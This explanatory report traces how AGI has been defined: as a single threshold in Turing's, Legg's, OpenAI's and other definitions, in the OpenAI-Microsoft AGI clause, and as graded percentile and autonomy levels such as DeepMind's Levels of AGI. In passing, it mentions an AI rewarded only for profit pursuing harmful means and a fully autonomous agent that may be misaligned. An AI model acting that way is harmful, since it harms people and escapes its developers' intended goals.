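# Human-level, expert, exceptional and superhuman general intelligence as capability thresholds

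## Artificial general intelligence as a single threshold

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks about as well as people can. These are mental tasks such as writing, calculating, planning a project or learning a new subject. The word "general" distinguishes AGI from narrow AI, which does one job, such as playing chess or filtering spam. Beyond that, people who use the term disagree about which tasks count, which people the system should be compared with and how well it has to perform.

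For most of the term's history, definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) have set a single capability threshold, meaning a stated level of performance that a system either reaches or does not reach under stated conditions. This report calls these single-threshold definitions. Newer proposals set several successively higher thresholds, usually at fixed percentiles of skilled adults.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, which lets researchers compare different systems. A score alone is hard to interpret. A program that gets 80 per cent of a set of legal questions right might be better than any lawyer or worse than all of them, and nobody knows which until lawyers have taken the same test. Percentiles express the result of that comparison. A system at the 90th percentile of a group scores at least as well as 90 per cent of its members. The percentile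 depends heavily on which group is chosen. On a contract-drafting test, the same program could be at the 95th percentile of all adults and at the 20th of contract lawyers.

### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud first used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article about military technologies. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) quote his definition in full in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI". Gubrud had in mind machines at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, which could gain general knowledge, reason with it and be of use in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a person's intelligence. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, also from Google DeepMind, quote the same passage without the words "industrial or military", which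 makes it read more like a theory of mind than it was. Half of Gubrud's test was the practical matter of whether a machine could stand in for a human at a factory or a command post. The other half, the comparison with the brain, concerned how the machine is built, and later authors mostly dropped it.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with the same phrase in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's article. He suggested it to Ben Goertzel as the title of a book, which Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin published in 2007. The essay *agi (disambiguation)* dates Legg's suggestion to 2002. The 2001 date is probably more reliable because Legg co-wrote both DeepMind papers that give it, though this also means that both depend on his recollection.

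In the 1990s AI was in one of its periodic slumps, and researchers who spoke of building real thinking machines risked their reputations. "People thought you were a nutcase", Goertzel recalls in an interview with Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, a *Scientific American* article of September 2026. This mood led the dissenters to want a new word, and "general" became their shared label.

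The 2007 book treated AGI as a kind of machine and set no threshold at human performance. How the machine's scores compared with a person's was secondary. Burnell and colleagues take from the book a definition of AGI as systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that can solve a variety of complex problems and learn to solve new ones unknown to them at their creation. In a 2026 essay on the term, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, quotes another sentence from the book, which describes AGI as a program that solves problems in many domains and controls itself, "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and dispositions". Goertzel and Pennachin also conceded that general intelligence was not a fully well-defined term. Goertzel has not changed his mind much, and told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary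 point."

The human line came in through a shorter formula that Legg and Goertzel also popularised, and it has been there ever since.

### Seven definitions and their gaps

A testable threshold would have to specify at least five things: which tasks, which people, how reliably the system must succeed, whether physical work counts, and whether the system must actually be doing the work or only be able to do it. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out that even people who agree on "AI that can match humans at most tasks" can still disagree about which tasks and which humans. None of the best-known definitions specifies all five. Morris and colleagues collected most of the wordings below.

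The oldest proposed threshold for artificial general intelligence predates the term by decades. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with an imitation game, in which a human judge exchanges text with an unseen partner and tries to tell whether the partner is a person or a machine. Whoever runs the game must decide how much time and skill the judge has and how often the machine must fool the judge. Morris and colleagues observe that large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, already pass some versions of the game, and that in practice it often shows how easy people are to fool. Turing's test has lasted less well than his idea of judging a machine by what it can do rather than what it is, which nearly all later definitions share. The philosopher John Searle's rival idea, "strong AI", requires the machine to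 have a mind, and scientists have no agreed method for determining whether it does.

Legg and Goertzel define AGI, without reference to a judge, as a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. It doesn't need a robot body or have to work like a brain. "Typically" could mean what nearly everyone can do, such as holding a conversation, following a recipe on paper or planning a trip, or it could mean what people do across their various occupations, including cardiology and patent law. The second reading sets a far higher bar.

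In *The Technological Singularity* (2015), Murray Shanahan shifted the emphasis from performing tasks to learning them. He describes AGI as a system that is not specialised for particular tasks but "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". A system that knows no bookkeeping could therefore qualify if it can learn it. The definition doesn't limit how much practice the system may use, so one that needs ten thousand times as many examples as an apprentice would still qualify. It also doesn't specify how well the system must perform once it has learned.

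Surveys of AI researchers use a related concept, high-level machine intelligence. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted under human review, paraphrase it as machines outperforming humans at every task. "Every" is the strictest word in any of these definitions, because the threshold is not met if people stay ahead at even one task. The same survey has a separate question about the full automation of labour, which requires economic deployment as well as ability, and respondents' median dates for the two are 69 years apart. Other factors may help explain the gap, but its size is a reason not to treat a definition of machines' capabilities as a forecast of their use.

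The most quoted definition is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Economic value is an attractive yardstick because wages and prices already exist. Morris and colleagues object that some tasks that require intelligence, such as those involving artistic creativity or emotional intelligence, have no clear price. They add that realising economic value seems to require deployment, which law or custom might block even when a system can do the job. The charter also doesn't specify whether physical labour counts. Read literally, the definition includes it, since much paid work is physical, but Morris and colleagues think OpenAI probably did not intend this because it closed its robotics division in 2021. It is also unclear whether "outperform humans" means outperforming the average worker in each trade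 or the best one.

The wording of even this definition varies. Fortune (2025) paraphrases it as the ability to do most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks at least as well as a human, which leaves out physical work and lowers "outperform" to "match". Toner found that OpenAI itself elsewhere refers to "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Definitions from Google DeepMind also vary. Toner lists one that requires human capability at *most* cognitive tasks and another, from its chief executive Demis Hassabis, that requires *all* the cognitive capabilities humans have.

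Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims made for language models, is the only one of the seven to put reliability into the definition. He asks for an intelligence that is "flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". In 2022 he added five concrete tasks:

- understand a film
- understand a novel
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
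- write a bug-free program of 10,000 lines
- turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into symbolic form

The kitchen task requires physical ability, which the other definitions tend to leave out. Most people cannot do the last two tasks, so the list does not describe the typical human either. Morris and colleagues accept that failing some of these tasks may show that a system is not AGI, but they doubt that completing all five would show that it is. Five tasks are a small sample, and developers can prepare for them once the list is public.

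Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, came closest to reducing the threshold to a single number. His "Modern Turing Test" gives an AI $100,000 and several months to turn it into $1 million. He proposed it as a test of "artificial capable intelligence", a step he named separately from AGI, though Morris and colleagues treat it as a definition of much the same thing. They like its emphasis on a long, many-step task in the open world, but point out that it is narrower than OpenAI's criterion and that a machine rewarded only for profit might pursue it by harmful means. The test also has almost no human baseline, because very few people could pass it, and a single lucky speculation would be enough to pass.

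| Definition | Tasks | People | Reliability | Physical work | Ability or deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Conversation in text | A human judge; skill open | Open | No | Ability |
| Legg and Goertzel | Cognitive tasks people typically do; list open | "People"; which ones open | Open | No | Ability |
| Shanahan | As broad a range as a human can do, after learning | "A human"; which one open | Open | Open | Ability to learn |
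| High-level machine intelligence (as paraphrased) | Every task | "Humans"; which ones open | Open | Yes, if "every" is literal | Ability |
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | "Humans"; which ones open | Open | Open | Disputed |
| Marcus's five tasks | Five named tasks | Mixed; some beyond most people | Comparable to humans; no rate given | Yes, the kitchen | Ability |
| Suleyman's test | Turn $100,000 into $1 million | None | Open; one success might do | Open | Real money, in the real world |

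The reliability column has the fewest entries. Only Marcus mentions reliability, and he gives no rate. The definitions also set the threshold for AGI at very different levels. On their own scale, Morris and colleagues place the definitions of Legg, Shanahan and Suleyman at about the level of the median skilled adult, and OpenAI's nearer the 99th percentile. One person may therefore use "AGI" to mean a system as capable as an ordinary competent professional, while another means a system close to the best in the field.

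### What one line is good for

Despite these gaps, there is a decent case for a single threshold. It is simple, and a laboratory can adopt a yes-or-no target as its mission, as several have. Morris and colleagues trace the goal of human-level intelligence back to the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI began as a field. A single threshold also defines an event that people can attach a date or a legal consequence to, which is not possible if progress is described only as a smooth curve.

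Some people use "AGI" to mean a point after which the world will be different. Toner calls this the "phase change" use of the term. Morris and colleagues write that rapid social change may follow once a system reaches the level of the median skilled adult, and they note that some researchers use AGI to mark the point at which extreme risks begin.

Crossing a single threshold could have abrupt effects even if machines' abilities rise smoothly. Suppose that machines do nine tenths of the steps in some process and people do the rest. The process still needs people and runs at roughly their speed. When machines take over the last tenth, the process no longer needs people, so its speed and cost can change abruptly even though the final gain in ability was no larger than the ones before it.

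However, that argument supports a threshold for a particular process much better than it supports one at general human parity, because research, accountancy and chip manufacture would each lose their last human step at a different time. This supports Toner's advice that someone who expects a phase change should name the milestone that would cause it and explain why. Her candidates include the full automation of AI research, AI as adaptable as a person, and AI that could keep itself supplied with energy and chips without human help. Sarma and colleagues recommend similar tripwires to governments. They say planners who assumed slow progress should revise their assumptions if AI systems complete software projects of several weeks on their own or substantially automate more than half of AI research. These thresholds keep the practical advantage of a single yes-or-no answer without trying to cover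 intelligence in general.

### The AGI clause

The best-documented attempt to treat AGI as a single threshold with practical consequences is the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. For years it included a clause that would end Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause's wording through successive announcements.

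In July 2019, when Microsoft made its first investment of $1 billion, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as preferred partner. The only public definition of AGI then was the sentence in the charter. Willison remarks that two companies that stake an agreement on AGI need a more concrete definition. In December 2024 *The Information*, a technology news outlet, reported that an undisclosed 2023 agreement between them contained one. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

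A sum of money is easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but it has very little to do with generality. A narrow product with a large enough market could in principle earn $100 billion, while a broadly capable system in a crowded market might not. The test was also less objective than it looks, because it depended on the *ability* to generate the profit, which somebody would have had to judge before the money came in.

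Under its contract with Microsoft, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune. OpenAI also had the most to gain from declaring it, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so prematurely. The companies changed the arrangement in October 2025. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI, and that Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and cover models developed after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. By then, the AGI clause had already lost much of its force, and its main remaining effects were on exclusivity and those research methods. In a joint statement that Microsoft published in February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining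 it were unchanged.

Two months later, on 27 April 2026, the companies amended their agreement. The new text, which OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) published in the same words, no longer mentions AGI. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison infers from that phrase that the AGI clause no longer applies, and press reports support him. A *Financial Times* report, which appeared in The Irish Times as *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), says the companies scrapped the clause. It quotes a person familiar with Microsoft's position, who was glad to be rid of "the fear of them triggering the AGI clause". Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that the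 companies also dropped the panel and any formal duty on OpenAI to announce that it has reached AGI.

The trigger was first a one-sentence definition, then a sum of money, then that sum with a panel to check it, and now it is a calendar date. The vagueness of AGI doesn't fully explain why the clause was dropped. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report that the immediate cause of the renegotiation was OpenAI's wish to sell through Amazon's cloud service, and the clause was one item in a larger trade. Still, Microsoft gave up something valuable partly for a guarantee against a declaration of AGI. "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty," the same person said. The episode is mixed evidence for the usefulness of a single threshold. Two large companies kept one in a contract for years, but they spent those years adding ways to decide whether it had been met,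 and then dropped it as the technology advanced.

### A vague target at close range

The clause became more awkward with time, as one would expect of a vague target that was getting closer. In the early 2000s every AI system was narrow, and all the definitions of AGI described something much broader and more capable, so it did not matter that one author had the average adult in mind and another the best scientists. Toner compares AGI to a fuzzy cloud that one can point at from a distance. Today's best systems are inside the cloud, beyond some people's definitions and well short of others', so the term no longer gives people a shared target.

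Her argument also assumes that the definitions are met at different times. Had AI advanced evenly, from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a human, a system would have met all of them within a short period, and the disagreement would hardly have mattered. Instead, AI has been jagged, meaning much stronger than people at some things and much weaker at others, in a pattern unlike any human's. A definition that stresses conversation and general knowledge can therefore be met years before one that stresses learning on the job or running a kitchen. If the jaggedness faded, the vagueness would become harmless again, so her case depends more on jaggedness than on vagueness.

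Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, observes that claims that AGI has already arrived often rest on some of the same evidence as claims that it is decades away. Musser describes how the term's meaning has shifted. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who holds that language models were general from the start, complains to him that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence or consciousness. He treats level and generality as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first language models were general but barely articulate. A single AGI threshold has to combine both dimensions, so people who weight them differently will set it in different places.

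Some of the people best placed to settle the definition of AGI have lost interest in doing so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, and The Decoder noted the irony that a contract worth billions still depended on it. He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have since talked about building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and said they would define what that means when they get there. A narrower target is an improvement only if someone defines it in advance, so this one has the same weakness as AGI.

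Toner's objections apply to badly specified thresholds, not to single thresholds in general. A single threshold can be precise if it specifies the tasks, the people used for comparison, the success rate and the conditions. However, there are many ways to make these choices and no authority to impose one, and the $100 billion test shows that a criterion can become precise by departing from what people meant. Even a perfect definition would not end the argument about AI's future. Sarma and colleagues, who describe AGI as "a family of related concepts", report that people who share definitions and information still disagree substantially about timelines and risk.

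Toner would stop using the term "artificial general intelligence". In 2023, Morris and colleagues preferred to keep the term but replace the single endpoint with graded levels, like those engineers already use for self-driving cars.

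## Human-level, expert, exceptional and superhuman as successive levels

Morris and colleagues proposed a framework that rates an AI system on both performance (depth) and generality (breadth). Performance is how well the system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches that performance. They posted the paper in November 2023, presented it at a machine-learning conference in July 2024 and revised it in September 2025.

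They drew six principles from nine earlier ideas of AGI:

1. Judge what a system can do, not how it does it. It need not think as people do or be conscious.
2. Count both generality and performance. A chatbot that will discuss any subject but often gets its sums wrong has only generality.
3. Include cognitive and metacognitive tasks, but do not require physical ones. Metacognitive tasks involve managing one's own thinking, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.
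4. Judge potential, not deployment. A system that can do a job counts even if nobody uses it.
5. Test tasks that people value in real life, even if they are harder to score than the usual benchmarks. The authors call this ecological validity.
6. Define a path with several levels instead of a single endpoint.

These principles answer two of the questions that older definitions left open. A system does not have to do physical work, and being able to do a task is enough. The percentiles in the grid below also give some information about the people used for comparison.

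### The grid

| Level | Threshold | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, a service where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2, as rated in 2023 |
| 2: Competent (human-level) | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | Not yet achieved, as rated in 2023 |
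| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | Not yet achieved |

"Skilled adults" are adults who have the skill in question, so the comparison group for English writing would include only people who are literate and fluent in English. A system's level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks, so a human-level system may be expert or even superhuman at some of them. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged the leading chatbots Emerging overall, because they were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy.

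"Levels of AGI" describes its ratings of existing systems as approximate, and its rating of DALL-E 2, an image generator, shows why. The paper rates DALL-E 2 as Expert because it makes better pictures than most people can draw, but adds that it may be only Competent in practice, because most users cannot write the prompts that get the best results. The rating therefore depends on how well the user writes prompts. It also compares DALL-E 2 with most people, although the paper's own rule calls for a comparison with people who can draw.

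The grid divides depth into six levels but breadth into only two, narrow and general. A system that handled forty kinds of office work well but could not learn another would have no obvious place in it.

### From "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional"

The June 2024 version still calls the 99th-percentile level "Virtuoso". Morris and colleagues renamed it "Exceptional" in the September 2025 revision but kept the percentile. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) had made the same change five months earlier in another DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, where they explain in a footnote that they think "Exceptional" describes the level better. Legg and Allan Dafoe co-wrote both papers.

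Shah and colleagues use Exceptional AGI to set the scope of their safety plan. They consider a system that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leave the new risks of superintelligence for later work. They call the level illustrative, because severe harms depend on different capabilities and don't all begin at the same level. For deciding on safeguards against misuse, they say developers should use thresholds for particular dangerous capabilities, each tied to a measurable score.

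Google's public announcement of the same paper set a much lower bar, describing AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks" (Google, 2025). This is a single threshold and sounds closer to Competent than to Exceptional. A reader of the announcement could easily have thought that the safety plan concerned weaker systems than it did.

### The rule behind the levels

The percentile levels all follow one rule. Let *T* be the set of tasks, *H* the reference group (the people who set the bar) and *r(t)* the percentile of *H* that the system reaches on task *t*. The system is at level *p* if the share of tasks on which it reaches at least the *p*-th percentile is no smaller than *q*:

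$$\frac{|\{t \in T : r(t) \ge p\}|}{|T|} \ge q$$

The value of *p* is 50 for human-level, 90 for expert and 99 for exceptional. The other levels are defined slightly differently. An emerging system is compared with an unskilled person, and a superhuman system has to outperform everyone.

Morris and colleagues fix *p* and describe *H* in general terms, but they explicitly leave *T* and *q* open. For *T*, they list kinds of ability that a benchmark should cover, including language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social skill, creativity and learning. They propose no benchmark, because they think building one is too complex and needs many organisations and disciplines. They also want the benchmark to stay open to new tasks, so an unchanged system could drop a level when tasks are added.

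Their remarks about *q* suggest different values. They define human-level performance as reaching the median on "most" cognitive tasks, which suggests anything over half. They then say that the required share will probably be very high but below 100 per cent, and give 90 per cent as an example without adopting it. They also write that finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot do adequately is enough to show that a system is not at a level. Taken strictly, that test comes close to requiring 100 per cent.

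Suppose that a system takes ten tests and reaches these percentiles of skilled adults:

99.5, 99, 97, 95, 92, 91, 90, 60, 55, 20

If *q* is 70 per cent, seven tasks have to qualify. The seventh-best result is at the 90th percentile, so the system is expert. If *q* is 90 per cent, nine tasks have to qualify. The ninth-best result is at the 55th percentile, so the system is human-level. If *q* is 100 per cent, every task has to qualify. The worst result is at the 20th percentile, so the system is below human-level. Readers could cite the same paper to call this system expert, if they take "most" literally, or human-level, if they adopt the 90 per cent rule.

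The choice of *T* can matter even more. Suppose the weakest task is learning an unfamiliar procedure, and the benchmark's designers split it into four tasks. The system again reaches the 20th percentile on each. There are now thirteen tasks, and with *q* still at 70 per cent, ten have to qualify. The system reaches even the median on only nine, so its rating falls from expert to below human-level.

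### Where the older definitions go

One advantage of the scale is that it accommodates definitions of AGI that otherwise contradict each other. Morris and colleagues place the view of Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI, at the Emerging level. They place Legg's and Shanahan's definitions higher, at Competent, and the definition in OpenAI's charter higher still, at Virtuoso (now Exceptional). Two people who argue about whether AGI exists may agree about what a system can do but have different levels in mind.

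The placements are judgements, though. If the charter's "outperform humans" means beating the median worker in most jobs, it belongs at Competent, two levels below where the paper places it. The paper gives no reason for choosing the higher reading. The scale helps people state which level they mean, but it cannot determine the intended level of an older definition that never specified one.

### Autonomy as a separate scale

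Morris and colleagues rate autonomy, or how much of the work people hand over, on a separate scale from capability. They do so because a highly capable system might act only when someone asks it a question, while a much weaker one might run unattended all day. The right-hand column of the table gives the kind of system they think is likely to make each level of autonomy workable.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Capability likely to be needed |
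|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | People do everything | None |
| 1: Tool | People control the task and automate small parts of it | Competent narrow AI |
| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | People and AI work as equals | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and people guide it or do sub-tasks | Expert AGI |
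| 5: Agent | The AI works fully autonomously | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

"Expert" is an unlucky name for autonomy level 4, since it is also the name of performance level 3.

Greater capability makes more autonomy possible, but people still decide how much to allow. *Levels of AGI* notes that even when cars can drive themselves anywhere, learners and driving examiners will want cars that do not. It also expects each level of autonomy to carry its own risks. People may lose skills when they use AI as a tool and trust it too much when they use it as a consultant, while a fully autonomous agent may be misaligned, pursuing goals that its developers did not intend.

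Later work on agents also separates autonomy from other abilities. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys ways of testing agents under five headings: autonomy, learning, goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment and consistency over time. It also shows how loosely people use the word "agent". OpenAI defines agents as systems that independently accomplish tasks for a user, a definition that a fairly limited system could meet. An agent in the table above has to act safely without constant supervision and know when to consult a person. Selling a product as an "agent" is therefore no evidence that it has reached Exceptional AGI.

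### Ladders without percentiles

OpenAI's own ladder mixes capability and autonomy. The company showed it to staff at a meeting in July 2024 and planned to share it with investors, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward human level problem solving* (2024). Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists its five stages:

1. Chatbots, which hold conversations
2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level
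3. Agents, which take actions
4. Innovators, which help with invention
5. Organizations, which do the work of an organisation

Executives told staff that OpenAI was at stage 1 and close to stage 2. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, reports that stage 2 meant solving basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate but no tools. She also noticed that the list omitted AGI, which might arrive at stage 4, stage 5 or a later stage that OpenAI had not described. The list also omitted superintelligence.

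These stages describe kinds of activity, which makes them easier to picture than percentiles, but their definitions don't put them in order. A simple program that fills in web forms takes actions, so it could count as an agent without reasoning like someone with a doctorate. Percentile levels are ordered, because a system that reaches the 90th percentile on a task also reaches the 50th. For the same *T*, *q* and *H*, every expert system is therefore also human-level.

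In *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, Chojecki (2025) criticises such ladders as descriptive and proposes one with numerical conditions. The name refers to Kardashev's ranking of civilisations by the energy they can extract. The scale runs from AAI-0 (fixed office automation) to AAI-5 (superintelligence), with "baby AGI" at AAI-3 and full AGI at AAI-4. It scores a system from 0 to 1 on ten axes, including planning, memory, generality, self-revision and economic throughput. Baby AGI requires at least 0.5 for generality and 0.7 for planning, and full AGI requires at least 0.9 for both.

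A system must also maintain and improve itself. To reach AAI-2, it must keep at least 80 per cent of its initial score for seven days while the software around it changes and no human repairs it. To reach AAI-3, it must find and install a new kind of tool that improves its results, and the improvement must disappear when evaluators disable the tool. A system that never modifies itself could fail these conditions even if it performed at the 99th percentile of skilled adults on every cognitive task.

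The numbers are less firm than they look. To get an axis score, an evaluator takes the raw result *r* and two reference points, a baseline *L* and a target *U*, and computes

$$\frac{r-L}{U-L}$$

with results below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. Suppose that a system gets a raw planning result of 80. With a baseline of 50 and a target of 90 its score is 0.75, enough for baby AGI. With a baseline of 60 and a target of 100 the score is 0.5, which is enough only for AAI-2. If the baseline is 50 and the target 83, it is about 0.91 and meets the planning condition for full AGI. Chojecki requires evaluators to publish the reference points and keep them fixed while they compare systems, which prevents some cheating, but somebody still has to choose them.

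An overall index combines the axes with a weighted geometric mean, so a zero on any axis makes the whole index zero. This penalises lopsided systems, as Chojecki intends, but it also gives AAI-0 and AAI-1 systems the same index of zero, because both score zero for self-revision.

Chojecki tested no real systems. The benchmark is only a description of the tasks it should contain, and the example results are synthetic. The scale specifies many more numbers than the Levels of AGI, but it leaves similar gaps in the tasks and comparisons needed to interpret those numbers.

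### The argument for stages

Morris and colleagues do not set out a formal argument for stages, but their case seems to rest on four premises.

Treating these levels as successive assumes that capability grows by degrees. If AI went from today's systems to superintelligence in one step, the levels in between would be of no use. Shah and colleagues lend some support to this view, as they assume that general capability will not make large sudden jumps as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually. They don't assume that progress will be gradual in calendar time, because AI systems that automate research could speed it up. AI could therefore pass through the levels in order but within a few months, leaving governments little time to act between them.

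The argument also depends on different levels having different consequences. Morris and colleagues expect mistakes in carrying out tasks to be a bigger problem at the lower levels, job losses to become a serious concern at Expert, and most worries about extreme risk to arise at Exceptional and above. These predictions are plausible but not backed by data. They also fit poorly with Shah and colleagues' statement that different harms depend on different capabilities.

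If the consequences do differ by level, people seem to need to tell the levels apart in order to prepare. With a single line at the median skilled adult, a system equal to an ordinary professional and one better than every scientist would get the same label. With a single line near the top, people would get no warning from the label about job losses that might come earlier.

Finally, evaluators must be able to determine which level a system has reached. This is the weakest premise, as the ten-task example shows. Morris and colleagues appeal to the standard levels of driving automation, which have helped regulators and carmakers talk about self-driving cars. That comparison supports the autonomy scale better than the grid, because engineers define the driving levels mainly by whether the person or the car does the driving, and under what conditions. They do not need a percentile of drivers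 or a list of everything a mind can do.

Even if all four premises hold, they show only that one threshold is too few, not that the thresholds should lie on a single scale of general capability. Toner's advice to name the particular milestone that matters would also give several thresholds, as do the dangerous-capability tests that Shah and colleagues describe. A general scale is better for describing overall progress, but a threshold for the relevant capability looks more useful for deciding when to restrict access to a system.

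### Vagueness, order and distance

The percentile levels share the same *T*, *q* and *H*, so anyone who settles those three settles every level up to exceptional. The objection that more thresholds bring more disagreement applies more strongly to OpenAI's ladder, because "take actions", "aid in invention" and "the work of an organisation" each need their own definition.

Still, adding thresholds creates more points at which an unsettled choice changes the result. With only the human-level threshold, the answer in the ten-task example is the same for every *q* up to 90 per cent. With the expert and exceptional thresholds added, the answer also changes at 70 and 20 per cent. A company that wanted a higher rating, or a regulator that wanted a lower one, would have more to argue about.

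Percentile levels are ordered by definition, but a system with uneven abilities can skip some of them. If *q* is 100 per cent, a system at the 99th percentile on nine tasks and the 20th on the tenth is below human-level. If its developers raise its performance on the tenth task to the 99th percentile, it becomes exceptional without ever having been human-level or expert. Goldman raised the similar possibility that OpenAI might skip a level or two on its own ladder and announce AGI.

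A system could also have the consequences associated with a level before reaching that level overall. It could be exceptional at advanced biochemistry while its overall rating was merely human-level, and it might be poor at knowing when to ask for help. Someone who watched only for Exceptional AGI would miss the danger. Morris and colleagues recognise that the order in which systems acquire skills may matter for safety, and they recommend that developers publish each model's mixture of levels. This is a good remedy, but accepting it means conceding much of the objection, because readers learn about the danger from the separate results and the overall level adds little.

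The numbered levels also look evenly spaced, and in terms of human ranks they nearly are. The odds that a randomly chosen skilled adult falls below the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles are 1 to 1, 9 to 1 and 99 to 1, so they grow ninefold from human-level to expert and elevenfold from expert to exceptional. Chojecki suggests a similar rule for his index, in which each new level multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, but he makes it optional for the levels up to full AGI.

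The difference in ability between one level and the next can vary widely. Suppose that on a proofreading test the median skilled adult finds 90 errors out of 100, the 90th percentile finds 94 and the 99th finds 97. Suppose also that on a hard mathematics test the corresponding results are 2, 15 and 60 problems out of 100. To climb the two levels from human-level to exceptional, a proofreading system needs to find only seven more errors, while a mathematics system has to solve 58 more problems, 45 of them between expert and exceptional.

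The distance from exceptional to superhuman is even harder to judge. Among a million skilled adults, about ten thousand are at or above the 99th percentile, and in some fields the best of them may be far better than the rest. A system can therefore improve a great deal and still be rated exceptional.

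## Breadth: which tasks count and how weaknesses are weighed

A rating such as "expert" depends on a list of tasks, and the Levels of AGI paper doesn't supply one. Researchers who have tried to supply one mostly start from either the mental abilities that psychologists measure in people or the work that employers pay for. Either list could count as "most cognitive tasks", but a system can do well on one and badly on the other.

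### Abilities or paid work

Theories of human cognition usually divide the mind into ten to twenty broad abilities, such as memory and reasoning, which is few enough to test them all and show the results on one chart. Lists of work activities and skills are much longer. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a later DeepMind paper with the same first author as Levels of AGI, cites a US government database of 232 work activities and a European one of about 14,000 skills. Since 14,000 skills are too many to test, evaluators have to pick a sample, and it is hard to find a principled way to do so.

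Results from tests of paid work are easy to interpret. A firm that wants its accounts done learns more from an accounting test than from a memory test. Ability tests predict how well people perform at work, but they may not predict how well machines do. Morris and colleagues warn that without research on that link, users and policymakers will struggle to tell whether a strength in some cognitive skill matters in practice.

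Paid work also changes, partly because of AI. OpenAI's charter defines its threshold in terms of "economically valuable work", and translation becomes a smaller part of that work if machines translate documents for almost nothing. A system could then end up further from the threshold because machines had succeeded at translation.

Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* compares OpenAI's September 2026 model with that charter definition. Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor scored 65.7 per cent and took 75 minutes. Astra also scored 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which tests workflows with several steps. These tests resemble jobs more than most benchmarks do. But the results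 include no comparison with people who do such work for a living, and three computer-based tests cover only a small part of the work in an economy.

### Ten domains from human psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed list of abilities. It defines AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It describes this as human-level AI, not "economy-level AI", which it calls Replacement AI and defines as a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

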